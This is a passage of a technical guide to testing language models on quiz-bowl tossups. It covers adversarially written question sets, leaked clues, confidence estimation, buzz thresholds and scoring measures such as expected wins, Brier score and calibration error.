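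Inviting writers to produce clues that draw confident wrong answers introduces a second bias, because it deliberately raises the number of overconfident errors, at least for GPT-3.5. The writers had no comparable tool to show them which clues made people confidently wrong, so the comparison with human players is biased against the models. GRACE can show that models make such errors, but its error rates do not apply to ordinary questions.

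A new test can limit both biases by filtering questions with models from several developers and leaving those models out of the final ranking. The same writers should also produce some tossups without seeing any model's guesses. If one system beats another only on the filtered questions, the filter is a likely reason.

### Checking accuracy clue by clue

The most basic check is to make the system guess at every prefix, whether or not it would buzz, and record how often it is right. Sung and colleagues report these figures for GRACE:

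| Share of clues revealed | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| 40% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| 60% | 30.6% | 32.1% |
| 80% | 40.4% | 42.9% |
| 100% | 52.2% | 53.8% |

Accuracy rises throughout, so on average the questions become easier for these models. But both models still miss nearly half the answers in the last row, which is a problem because the giveaway should be easy. Part of the reason may be the instruction to give the title of a Wikipedia page even when the answer was an adjective such as "linear". An average can also hide individual questions that get easier and then harder, so a tester should look at the sequence of right and wrong guesses for each question.

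### Checking with people

Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 TrickMe questions with 60 from a national high school championship and read them to intermediate and expert players. On the TrickMe questions, players buzzed with 41.6% of the text remaining and were right 89.7% of the time. On the championship questions, they buzzed with 28.3% remaining and were right 84.2% of the time. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the difference in buzz timing was statistically significant. The TrickMe questions, which had stumped computers, were if anything easier for people than the championship questions.

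For GRACE, 15 players each answered 35 to 40 questions in a survey and gave a guess after every clue. Their accuracy rose steadily as more clues appeared. Guessing so often is tiring, and one player called the task "remarkably hard", so testers who use this method should keep sessions short.

Human answers can also reveal a question that is faulty rather than hard. The AdvScore method in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, which shares several authors with GRACE, uses item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each player a skill β and each question a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

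P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

When γ is large, skilled players are much more likely to answer correctly than unskilled ones. When γ is near zero, skill makes no difference, which is a warning sign. The method then scores each question as

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ),

where μ is the chance of a correct answer for skilled people minus the chance for skilled models, δ is the disagreement among experts, and κ rises with the information the question gives about skill. A positive score means that skilled people do better than skilled models.

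Sung and colleagues intend δ to penalise ambiguous questions, but the formula does this poorly. They calculate δ from the spread in the experts' estimated chances of success. If γ is zero, every estimate is 50% and the spread is zero, so the penalty disappears, although the question still scores zero because μ is also zero. The spread, and so the penalty, is largest when a question separates the best experts from the rest, which a good question should do. A tester should therefore also read the wrong answers. If strong players keep giving the same one, as they might with "Atlanta", the clue probably fits that answer too.

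Good checking can eliminate many questions. The same team collected 399 questions for AdvQA, a set of shorter trivia questions, but kept only 182 after editing and comments from expert players.

### Checking clue length

Two players who buzz halfway through different questions may have heard different amounts of text. TrickMe questions average 107 words and the ordinary test questions 134. If the 60 questions of each kind in the human test were typical in length, players heard about 63 words of a TrickMe question before buzzing and 96 of a championship question. That gap is wider than the gap between the percentages. Buzz positions from different sets should therefore be reported in words as well as percentages.

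Published question lengths also need checking. Sung and colleagues report that GRACE questions are 575 to 650 words long, but the samples they print have around 100 words, so the figure probably refers to characters. They also report 4.74 sentences per TrickMe question, while the totals from Wallace and colleagues give 5.4. Programs that split text into sentences often produce different counts, which changes the results if each sentence is a decision point.

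Testing a model on more prefixes of each tossup locates its buzz more precisely but requires more calls to the model. A GRACE clue averages 13 words and can be shorter than a sentence. QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* mentions up to about 20 prefixes per tossup.

### Looking for leaked and reused clues

Training data can contain a whole test question, or just a clue that the question's writer reused from an older one. Rodriguez and colleagues separated their training and test questions by date, which keeps exact copies of later questions out of the training data, but old clues still appeared in new questions. One test tossup on the Mughal emperors began "A holder of this title commissioned" and went on to mention miniatures for *Tales of a Parrot*. A training question began with the same six words and mentioned miniatures for the *Tutinama*, the same book under its Persian name.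 Every guesser they tested got the answer after one sentence.

A search for shared phrases would have found this pair but missed the translated title. Wallace and colleagues removed questions copied from the existing data, then measured how many words and phrases in the remaining questions also appeared in training questions with the same answer. TrickMe shared slightly more two-word phrases with the training questions than ordinary test questions did (8% against 5%), yet programs did worse on it. It shared fewer names of people, places and works, so a repeated name may be a better warning than a repeated phrase that a question is easy for a search program.

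Rewording a clue is a more direct test. A neural network correctly answered "turbulence" to a clue that began "This phenomenon", but got it wrong when Rodriguez and colleagues replaced "phenomenon" with "event" or "occurrence". "Phenomenon" had appeared 23 times in the 27 training questions about turbulence. Failing after such a harmless change suggests that the system was matching the wording of old questions.

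Testers of large language models usually cannot search the training data for their questions, but they can give the model the first half of a question and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the remaining clues almost word for word, the question was very probably in the training data, though it may have been there even if the model does not reproduce them. Testers can also compare the model's results on the existing questions with its results on new tossups by the same writers at the same difficulty. A large drop on the new tossups points to a leak, in which case an early buzz on an existing question would be a sign that the model had memorized the text.

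Preventing leaks is easier than dealing with them afterward. QANTA's rules for its 2026 contest require original, unpublished questions and forbid writers to communicate with the computer teams. The ban matters because writers had to submit their questions by June 7, ten days before the final deadline for systems. GRACE and TrickMe, however, are public, so a model trained since their release may have seen their questions.

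A clue can also mislead by being too recent. A GRACE tossup on the haka, the Māori ceremonial dance, mentions a protest march in New Zealand in November 2024. A model whose training data end before then cannot know about the march, so failing on that clue is weak evidence about its knowledge of the haka.

### How question sets wear out

TrickMe questions were hard for the programs of 2018, but Sung and colleagues report in *GRACE* that GPT-4, released in 2023, answered about 80% of them correctly after seeing only 60% of the clues. At the same point in GRACE questions, GPT-4 was right 31% of the time. Sung and colleagues also say that accuracy on TrickMe stays two to four times as high as on GRACE. This cannot be true at the end of the question, where GPT-4's accuracy on GRACE is 52% and twice that would exceed 100%.

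In 2020, TrickMe had the highest AdvScore of the four sets compared, but this score also fell sharply over the next four years as newer models entered the calculation. Its overall score was still positive, at 0.13, compared with 0.31 for AdvQA. A positive score is compatible with GPT-4's strong result because the pool of ten models also included much weaker ones.

Models' scores may have risen because the models became more capable or because they had trained on the questions, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. In either case, the early clues are no longer hard enough. If a model is already right 80% of the time after seeing 60% of a question, most of its correct buzzes will come in the first part of the question, and the later clues will test only the few answers it has not yet found.

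The GRACE figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o describe models from 2023 and 2024, and the set may not be as hard for a model from 2026. Repeating the accuracy check takes 1,236 guesses if the model answers once per sentence. If accuracy is already high after the first sentence, the set can no longer show how early the model knows the answer, and the tester needs new questions.

### Image clues

For 2026, QANTA added images to its tossups, including photographs, artworks, maps, diagrams and scientific figures. Like a text clue, an image should be recognisable to an expert on the answer but not so famous that it gives the answer away. The text before the image must be enough for a skilled player to answer without seeing it, and the text after it must add something new.

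In a tossup on *The Magic Flute*, for example, a picture of a flute would be useless early on. Karl Friedrich Schinkel's 1815 stage design for the Queen of the Night, with its dome of stars, would be better, because many opera lovers know it but most other people don't. But it is all over the internet, often with a caption naming the opera. The contest requires legally usable images, and freely licensed ones tend to be widely copied, so a writer should run a reverse image search as well as a text search.

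Images also make it harder to compare human and machine buzz positions. According to QANTA's *Rules Overview*, people see an image while the moderator reads the text it belongs to, but computer systems receive it only when the moderator has finished that text, to allow for human reaction time. A person who buzzes during that text may have used an image the machine had not yet received, so an earlier human buzz there does not show that the person needed less information.

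QANTA's writing interface shows writers how computer systems handle a draft, so image questions can acquire the same filtering bias as GRACE. The public leaderboard combines image and text-only questions in a single score. One entry with "Multimodal" in its name had a tossup score of −0.05, but we can't tell from that score whether the images or the text caused the trouble. A tester could run each image question with and without its image and compare the guesses at the same prefix.

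## Getting answers, confidence and a decision from a language model

A language model receives text and returns text. It cannot listen to a moderator and interrupt, so the tester has to simulate the buzz. Sung and colleagues worked out where each model would buzz before their live matches, so only the human players decided in real time. When the moderator reached a model's buzz point, the organisers sounded a buzz and announced the model's guess.

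The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Cut the tossup into prefixes.
2. Give the model the shortest prefix and ask for its best guess.
3. Obtain a confidence in that guess.
4. Apply a buzz rule, such as "buzz if confidence exceeds 80%".
5. If the rule says wait, move on to the next prefix. Otherwise, record the guess, the confidence and the buzz position.
6. Judge whether the guess matches the answer.

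Stopping at the first buzz saves money, but continuing to the end of the tossup is usually worth the expense. The tester then has a stored guess and confidence for every prefix and can try other buzz rules without querying the model again.

### Setting up the queries

Shorter steps between prefixes quickly increase the total input, because each prefix repeats all the earlier words. For a 100-word tossup, five equal steps require 300 words of input, 20 steps require 1,050, and a query after every word requires 5,050.

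More queries also give the model more chances to buzz on a wrong guess. If a wrong guess has an independent 2% chance of passing the threshold at each prefix, the chance of a wrong buzz is about 10% over five prefixes and 33% over 20. The real increase is smaller because guesses at neighbouring prefixes tend to be alike, but a threshold tuned with one query per sentence may still be too low for a test that queries every few words.

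The tester also has to decide whether to show the model its earlier guesses. Sung and colleagues built each prompt from the clues alone. In one continuing conversation, a model can keep track of candidates it has ruled out, as a person would, but it may also repeat a guess only because it is already in the text. Separate requests avoid this, so getting the same guess in several of them is better evidence of a stable opinion.

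Sung and colleagues also added similar past quiz-bowl questions, with their answers, to each prompt to reduce invented answers and show the model what form a guess should take. However, a past question may contain the same clue, and then the model can copy the answer. The result therefore depends on both the model and the archive of past questions. A tester who only wants to show the format can use the same few examples for every tossup.

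Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user. This tends to improve accuracy but makes it expensive to query the model on every prefix. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. At that limit, one pass through GRACE's 1,236 sentences would take 74 million tokens. By contrast, Das and Provath spent $0.14 on their whole official tossup evaluation with GPT-4.1-mini. One way to save money is to query at the end of each sentence, then use shorter steps only within the sentence where the buzz occurred. This can miss a brief spike in confidence in an earlier sentence.

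### Deciding whether a guess is correct

Quiz-bowl questions come with marking instructions. For a GRACE tossup on ice, the moderator also accepts "frozen water" and "icebergs". If a player says "snow", "glaciers" or "water", the moderator has to ask for a more specific answer. Unless the tester sends a similar follow-up request to a model that answers "water", the model can lose points for an answer that a person could have corrected.

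Sung and colleagues marked guesses with PEDANT, a program that judges whether two answers are equivalent, and had the question editors check the results. A language model can also act as the judge. Chhikara (2025) used GPT-4o-mini this way in *Mind the Confidence Gap* and found that smaller judge models often misclassified answers.

The choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared automatic graders with carefully checked labels for 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of them, while a program that searched for listed answers and standard phrases agreed on 83.8%. Switching to the simpler program changed the outcome of two of the paper's hypothesis tests. In a buzz test, marking a correct answer wrong lowers the model's measured accuracy and also creates a false case of overconfidence.

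### Five sources of confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the four tokens of "Vincent van Gogh" have probabilities of 50%, 99%, 99% and 99%. Their product, 49%, is the probability of that exact text. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which is 83%. Sung and colleagues' main text describes the ordinary average, which is 87%. Both averages obscure the model's uncertainty, which is almost all in the first token. The product is too low when the model might also have written the same answer another way, such as "Van Gogh", because the two versions share the probability.

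Written reasoning makes token probabilities harder to interpret. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be Van Gogh", the model may repeat the name with near certainty, however weak the argument was. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers.

Any model that can follow the instruction can state its confidence as a percentage. Sung and colleagues asked for the guess and its probability in the same reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a second request, which includes the question and the model's full response and asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

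Stated percentages tend to be too high, especially on hard questions. Chhikara found that GPT-4o was right 35% of the time on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, and that its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 45 percentage points. On the easier TriviaQA, it was right 90% of the time and the gap was 7 points. One model answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence when asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. Stated confidence is therefore likely to be least reliable on the first clues of a tossup, which are the hardest.

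Das and Provath noticed that their model became overconfident when it saw an isolated number or equation. They changed the prompt to tell it to keep its confidence at a safe baseline in such cases unless it also had a named person or thing, an explicit formula or several independent clues that agreed. They report that this reduced errors on science questions.

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked for the probability of every possible answer instead of just the best guess. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, their method matched the best confidence scores of the strongest competing method with just over a sixth of the computation. In a tossup the model has to supply the candidates itself, so the list needs an entry for "something else", as in "Van Gogh 50%, Gauguin 30%, something else 20%".

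An evaluator can also combine a stated figure with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that averages the midpoints of the ranges for each first digit the model might write after "0.", weighted by the probability of that digit. If the model has a 60% chance of writing 9 and a 40% chance of writing 6, a single reply would show only one of those digits, but the method gives a confidence of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 83%.

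A tester can estimate confidence without asking the model for it by measuring agreement among repeated samples, a method often called self-consistency. The tester sends the same prefix several times with some randomness in the model's output and counts the most common answer. Seven "Van Gogh" replies out of ten give a confidence of 70%. This can reveal when a model's answers are unstable, but if the model always confuses two painters, its wrong answer will get high confidence. Each additional sample also requires more computation.

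The model can also judge its own answer. The tester shows it the question and its guess, asks whether the guess is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true", which researchers call P(True). Moon asked each question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results, since models can favour whichever option comes first. The result was still not a usable probability. Under a rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.75 points for declining to answer, answering only when raw P(True) passed a threshold scored 0.65 points per question, less than the 0.75 for never answering.

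The fifth source is a trained buzzer.

### How to train a buzzer

Rodriguez and colleagues built theirs for a guesser that gave every possible answer a score, with all the scores adding up to one. The top score was often higher than the guess's real chance of being right, so they trained a second program on patterns in the scores. At each word, its inputs included:

- the ten highest scores, in a normalised form
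- the gaps between those scores
- the change in the top guess's score since the previous step
- whether the top guess had changed rank since the previous step

A threshold on the top score alone ignores the runner-up's score and whether the top score has been rising. A top score of 40% means little if the runner-up has 38%, but it is more promising if the runner-up has 3% and the top score has been rising steadily.

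Rodriguez and colleagues tried two small neural networks, a standard one and a recurrent one, which carries information forward from earlier words. On test questions, both were more than 80% accurate at predicting whether the top guess was correct. That accuracy is a poor guide to points scored, because a single wrong buzz early in a tossup ends it, however good the later predictions would have been.

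The buzzer trained on questions that the guesser had not trained on. A guesser is more accurate on questions it has already seen, so a buzzer trained on those would learn to overestimate the guesser's accuracy on new ones. The same precaution applies to a language model.

Most language models do not provide a ranked list of every possible answer, but a tester can get similar inputs for training a buzzer by sampling answers repeatedly or asking the model for a probability distribution over answers. The tester can also add the position in the question and the model's stated confidence percentage. A buzzer trained this way learns the patterns in one model's guesses, so it needs retraining when the tester switches to another model.

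### Which source works best with reasoning models

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. They compared stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers, and the average of the two. They scored each with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

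| Subject | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Science and related subjects | 73.8% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Humanities and social subjects | 68.5% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| History only | 63.6% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| Philosophy only | 71.7% | 75.9% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 78.2% |

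Two samples scored on both agreement and stated confidence did better in every row than eight samples scored on either signal alone. Suppose two samples both say "Van Gogh" with 90% stated confidence. The combined score is 95%. If the second sample says "Gauguin" instead, agreement falls to 50% and the combined score to 70%. A threshold of 80% would accept the answer in the first case and reject it in the second.

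For a reasoning model, a sensible starting point is to take two samples per prefix and ask for a confidence percentage. However, the history scores are low, and quiz bowl has many history questions. AUROC measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, not calibration, so a combined score of 95% doesn't mean a 95% chance of being correct. Agreement between samples may work better on tossups than it did in these tests, because tossups have no answer options and two samples are less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance.

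*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares stated confidence with token probabilities, which Del and colleagues did not test, in tasks such as detecting unsafe text and invented facts. It finds token probabilities better where false alarms must be rare. When the threshold allowed false alarms in only 1% of negative cases, stated confidence caught an average of 15.5% of positive cases with reasoning and 10% without it. This matters for buzzing when a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty, because the tester then needs a strict threshold.

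The GRACE results also vary by model. For GPT-4o, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 22 points with stated confidence and 35 with token probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it was 69 points with stated confidence and 40 with token probabilities. The two methods are not fully comparable, because only the stated-confidence prompt let the model answer "None" if it did not know. Both models are also older and answer without long reasoning. A tester should compare at least two sources of confidence on the model under test before choosing one.

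### Tuning the threshold

One way to deal with overconfidence is to correct the confidence before applying a threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, corrected GPT-4o's token probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant, 4.1, using 1,000 separate questions. With only two options, this correction would turn 99% into 75%.

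A tester can also leave the confidence uncorrected and look for the threshold that gives the best results on a separate set of tossups. Suppose a model plays 100 of them without an opponent:

| Threshold | Buzzes | Correct | Points at +10 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 55 | 375 |
| 80% | 75 | 54 | 435 |
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 340 |

The best confidence threshold here is 80%, even if the model is right only 72% of the time when its confidence passes that level. With a human opponent, the tester also has to count the questions the opponent answers while the model waits.

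Sung and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise expected wins, the estimated chance of answering correctly before a typical human player does. According to their main text, they used records of people playing older, ordinary questions, but according to their appendix, they used a 2023 exhibition in which expert players faced ChatGPT. The thresholds were −0.03 for the GPT models and −0.05 for Mistral, a smaller open model. These values fit the formula in the appendix, which sums the logarithms of the token probabilities, but not an average of probabilities, which can't be negative. On that reading, the GPT models buzzed when the product of the probabilities exceeded 97%, and Mistral when it exceeded 95%.

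A threshold on the product of token probabilities penalises long answers. A GPT model would wait on a four-token answer with each token at 99%, because the product is 96%, but it would buzz on a one-token answer at 97.5%. Expected wins accounts for the lost chance to answer later after a wrong buzz, but not for the 5-point penalty, so a threshold tuned on it can be too low for a match that deducts points.

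The difference between the tuning questions and the test questions may matter more. GRACE's writers looked for clues that draw confident wrong answers, so a guess with a product of 97% is probably less likely to be right on their questions than on ordinary ones. A threshold tuned on ordinary questions would then allow too many buzzes. This mismatch may explain some of the rashness that players noticed in GPT-4.

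In Moon's tests, a correction tuned on one set of questions transferred badly to another. Moon adjusted P(True) on TriviaQA to match the share of correct answers, then applied the same adjustment to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. With a 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had never answered. In the opposite direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the models answered too few questions. Results also depended on the number of tuning questions. At the same threshold, one model scored worse than never answering when the adjustment was tuned on 100 questions with known answers, and slightly better when it was tuned on 200.

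The best tuning set therefore consists of tossups that are kept out of the final test but match it in writers, difficulty and prefix length. If there are too few of these, the tester should report results at several thresholds instead of relying on one.

QANTA's submission page lets entrants combine two thresholds, one for the stated confidence and an optional one for the token probability. The system is more cautious if it must meet both and buzzes sooner if it can meet either. The thresholds need tuning together because the best value for one depends on the other.

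### Telling the model the payoffs

A tester can explain the scoring and let the model decide whether to buzz, as a human player does, instead of applying a threshold from outside. This works only if the model bases its decision on both its confidence and the payoffs.

Kumaran and colleagues tested the first condition. They turned SimpleQA into four-option questions and first made each model choose an option. They measured its confidence from the token probabilities and, in a separate request, from its own rating. Then they asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option for declining to answer.

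GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones it declined, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant information or the question's wording and topic. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, they changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured how its activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence most and 7.0% when they raised it most. They attributed 67% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

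A model that acts on its confidence can still make poor decisions. When GPT-4o was free to decline, its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of the questions to 13.4%, but its right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. At 10 points for a right answer and minus 5 for a wrong one, its average score per question would have dropped from 4.6 points to 2.3. The prompt is partly responsible, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

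In a last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it declined far too often. When the threshold was 46%, it answered only half the time at 80% confidence. By the same fitted formula, it would need about 73% confidence to answer half the time under a threshold of one third, the break-even for a buzz at the last clue. Gemma hardly reacted to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

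The models' own confidence ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers. But for all four models, the ratings helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities. A tester who wants to explain a model's buzzes should therefore record both.

Moon examined the second condition, whether models respond to the payoffs, using a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and declining earns t points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

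With t at 0.75, the models declined an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. The payoff had almost no effect. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share of declined questions by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher reward for declining should never make a model decline less. On 13.5% of the questions, on average, a model declined at one value of t and answered at a higher one.

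The models might have failed because they did not know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon told the model the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. The average score was 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring t) to 1 (following the rule exactly). Raising t also had very little effect on the share of questions declined by eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, changing it by between −0.6 and 4.8 points when the prompt included the "I abstain" line.

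Leading commercial models seem to respond more to the confidence threshold, t. According to Moon, the four that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more questions as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than if they had never answered.

Using an external threshold did make the answer rate depend on the payoffs. With P(True) adjusted on the same kind of questions, the share answered fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The threshold clearly beat the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but the differences at the two higher values were tiny. Training was less reliable. One model trained with t at 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more.

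Neither study let the models wait for another clue. In a tossup, "do not buzz" means "hear more" until the last prefix, where it means giving up the question. The prompt has to explain this, because a model that treats waiting as giving up may buzz too early.

A tester who lets the model decide when to buzz can adapt Moon's consistency check by running the same tossups with penalties of 0, 5 and 20 points for a wrong buzz. A higher penalty should never lead to an earlier buzz on the same tossup, apart from random variation in the model's output. The tester should also reword the instructions without changing the points. If rewording changes the buzz times more than changing the penalty does, the timing mainly reflects the prompt's wording, and an external threshold is the better choice.

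## Scoring early answers and stated confidence

A tester who has stored a guess and a confidence for every prefix can calculate many scores from them, and these often rank systems differently. In an invented example, a model plays four tossups, each with four clues of equal length, and buzzes the first time its confidence exceeds 80%. The table shows whether its guess was right after each clue and how confident it was, with the buzzes in bold.

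| Tossup | Clue 1 | Clue 2 | Clue 3 | Clue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, 60% | **Right, 90%** | Right, 90% | Right, 90% |
| 2 | Wrong, 20% | **Wrong, 90%** | Right, 60% | Right, 90% |
| 3 | Right, 20% | Wrong, 20% | Right, 60% | **Right, 90%** |
| 4 | Wrong, 20% | Wrong, 20% | Wrong, 60% | Right, 60% |

### Points, precision and position

Points per question is the total score divided by the number of tossups, including those on which the model never buzzed. If a correct buzz earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 5 and there is no opponent, the model scores 10 − 5 + 10 + 0 = 15, or 3.75 per question. If a human opponent would answer tossups 1 and 3 correctly at clue 3 and the other two at clue 4, the model still gains 10 points on tossup 1 and loses 5 on tossup 2, but the opponent answers tossup 3 first. The model's average falls to 1.25 with no change in its own answers or timing.

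A points scheme can also make a correct answer worth less the later it comes. To rank the people in GRACE's survey, Sung and colleagues gave 20 − 20s points for a correct buzz, where s is the share of clues seen, and took away 5 for a wrong one. A correct buzz therefore earned 10 points halfway through and none at the end.

Buzz precision is 67% in the invented run, because two of the three buzzes were correct. A more cautious model that buzzed only on tossup 1 would have a precision of 100% but score fewer points. Precision should therefore be reported with buzz frequency, which is 75% here (three tossups out of four).

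The model buzzed at 50%, 50% and 100% of the way through the questions, an average of 67%. This average includes wrong buzzes, so a model that buzzes rashly looks fast. If the model had not buzzed on tossup 2, its average would have been 75%, which looks worse. Reporting the average positions of correct buzzes (75%) and wrong buzzes (50%) separately is better.

Buzz position also needs a clear unit. QANTA's leaderboard defines it as an average token position, while Das and Provath describe it as a normalised point in the question. A position of 60 could therefore mean 60 tokens or 60% of the text.

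### Expected wins

Playing against people is slow, and many test questions have no record of human play. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore estimate how often a system would beat an average player from records of play on the practice website Protobowl. They define

π(t) = 1 − N_t / N,

where t is the position in the question from 0 to 1, N is the number of records, and N_t is the number in which the player had answered correctly by position t. π(t) is therefore the share of players who have not yet answered correctly. (Their text describes it as the share who have, which is the reverse of the formula.)

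They then fit a cubic curve to the records, but the printed equation has lost its constant. It gives 0 at the start of the question, where it should give 1 because nobody has answered yet, and −0.61 at the end, which is impossible for a share. The web version of Rodriguez and colleagues' paper has the same slip as the PDF, and Sung and colleagues copy it. With the constant restored, the curve is

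π(t) = 1 + 0.0775t − 1.278t² + 0.588t³.

Its value is 0.95 a quarter of the way through, 0.79 halfway, 0.59 at three quarters and 0.39 at the end. The last value is good evidence for the correction because it implies that 61% of players answer correctly by the end, and the average player on the website was right about 60% of the time.

To calculate expected wins, the tester gives each correct buzz the value of π at its position and everything else zero, then averages over the questions. The model in the example gets 0.79 for tossup 1 and 0.39 for tossup 3, so its expected wins are 1.18 / 4, or about 30%.

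Rodriguez and colleagues also use the measure to score a guesser alone, by pairing it with an oracle buzzer. In the invented run, an oracle would answer tossups 1 and 3 at clue 1, tossup 2 at clue 3 and tossup 4 at clue 4, which gives expected wins of 72%. But the guess on tossup 3 was right at clue 1, wrong at clue 2 and right again from clue 3. The original formula adds up the credit for every position at which the guess is right, so such a guess earns credit twice.

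Rodriguez and colleagues' stable variant gives credit only if the current guess and all later ones are right. Tossup 3 then earns credit at clue 3, and the oracle's expected wins fall to 63%. The model's actual 30% is 33 points lower because the buzzer buzzed with a wrong answer on tossup 2, too late on tossups 1 and 3, and not at all on tossup 4.

A tester should also give the credit only once per question. Rodriguez and colleagues say they divide by the number of question–position records, which would average the credit over all prefixes, but their results don't fit that description. Their keyword-search program was right 6.2% of the time after the first sentence and 54.5% at the end. If the first sentence takes up a fifth of the question, and accuracy was at most 6.2% during it and at most 54.5% afterwards, the average credit over all prefixes could not have been above about 32%. They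 report expected wins of 38.8%, which is easily possible with one credit per question.

The expected wins measure gives a lot of weight to the middle of the question. BERT, a language model from 2018, was more accurate than keyword search after the first sentence, with 9.3% accuracy, but less accurate by the end of the question, with 47.0%. Its expected wins score was only 31.6%.

π(t) describes an average player on an average question. On the ten most-played questions in one of their held-out sets, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the curve gave too much credit for early buzzes. Expected wins also leaves out the penalty for a wrong buzz. A tester can add it by giving a correct buzz 10π(t) points and a wrong one −5π(t), on the assumption that a wrong buzz costs points only if the human has not already answered. The invented run then scores 1.96 points per question.

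### Brier score and expected calibration error

None of the measures so far uses the confidence value itself. A buzz at 81% counts exactly as much as a buzz at 99%. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²,

where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right guess at 90% confidence adds 0.01, a wrong one at 60% adds 0.36, and a wrong one at 90% adds 0.81. The 16 guesses in the run add up to 2.66, so the Brier score is 0.166.

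The best way to get a low Brier score is to be honest. If a guess has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is smallest when c = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

But a low Brier score does not show that the model knows much. If a model reports its true chance of being right, p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.09 when p is 10%. A model that is nearly always wrong and reports a confidence near zero will therefore score very well. System A in the first section, which was right 20% of the time and always reported 20%, has a Brier score of 0.16. System B, which was right 80% of the time and always reported 95%, has a slightly worse score of 0.18.

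Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks only at calibration. The tester sorts the guesses into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of guesses. GRACE uses ten bins. The invented run fills three:

| Confidence | Guesses | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 20 points |
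| 90% | 6 | 5 (83%) | 7 points |

The ECE is 8.75 points, or 0.0875 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model could have had an ECE of zero by reporting 62.5% every time, since 10 of its 16 guesses were right. But its confidence would then have had no discrimination between right and wrong guesses, and its Brier score would have risen to 0.234. A model can therefore have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for deciding when to buzz.

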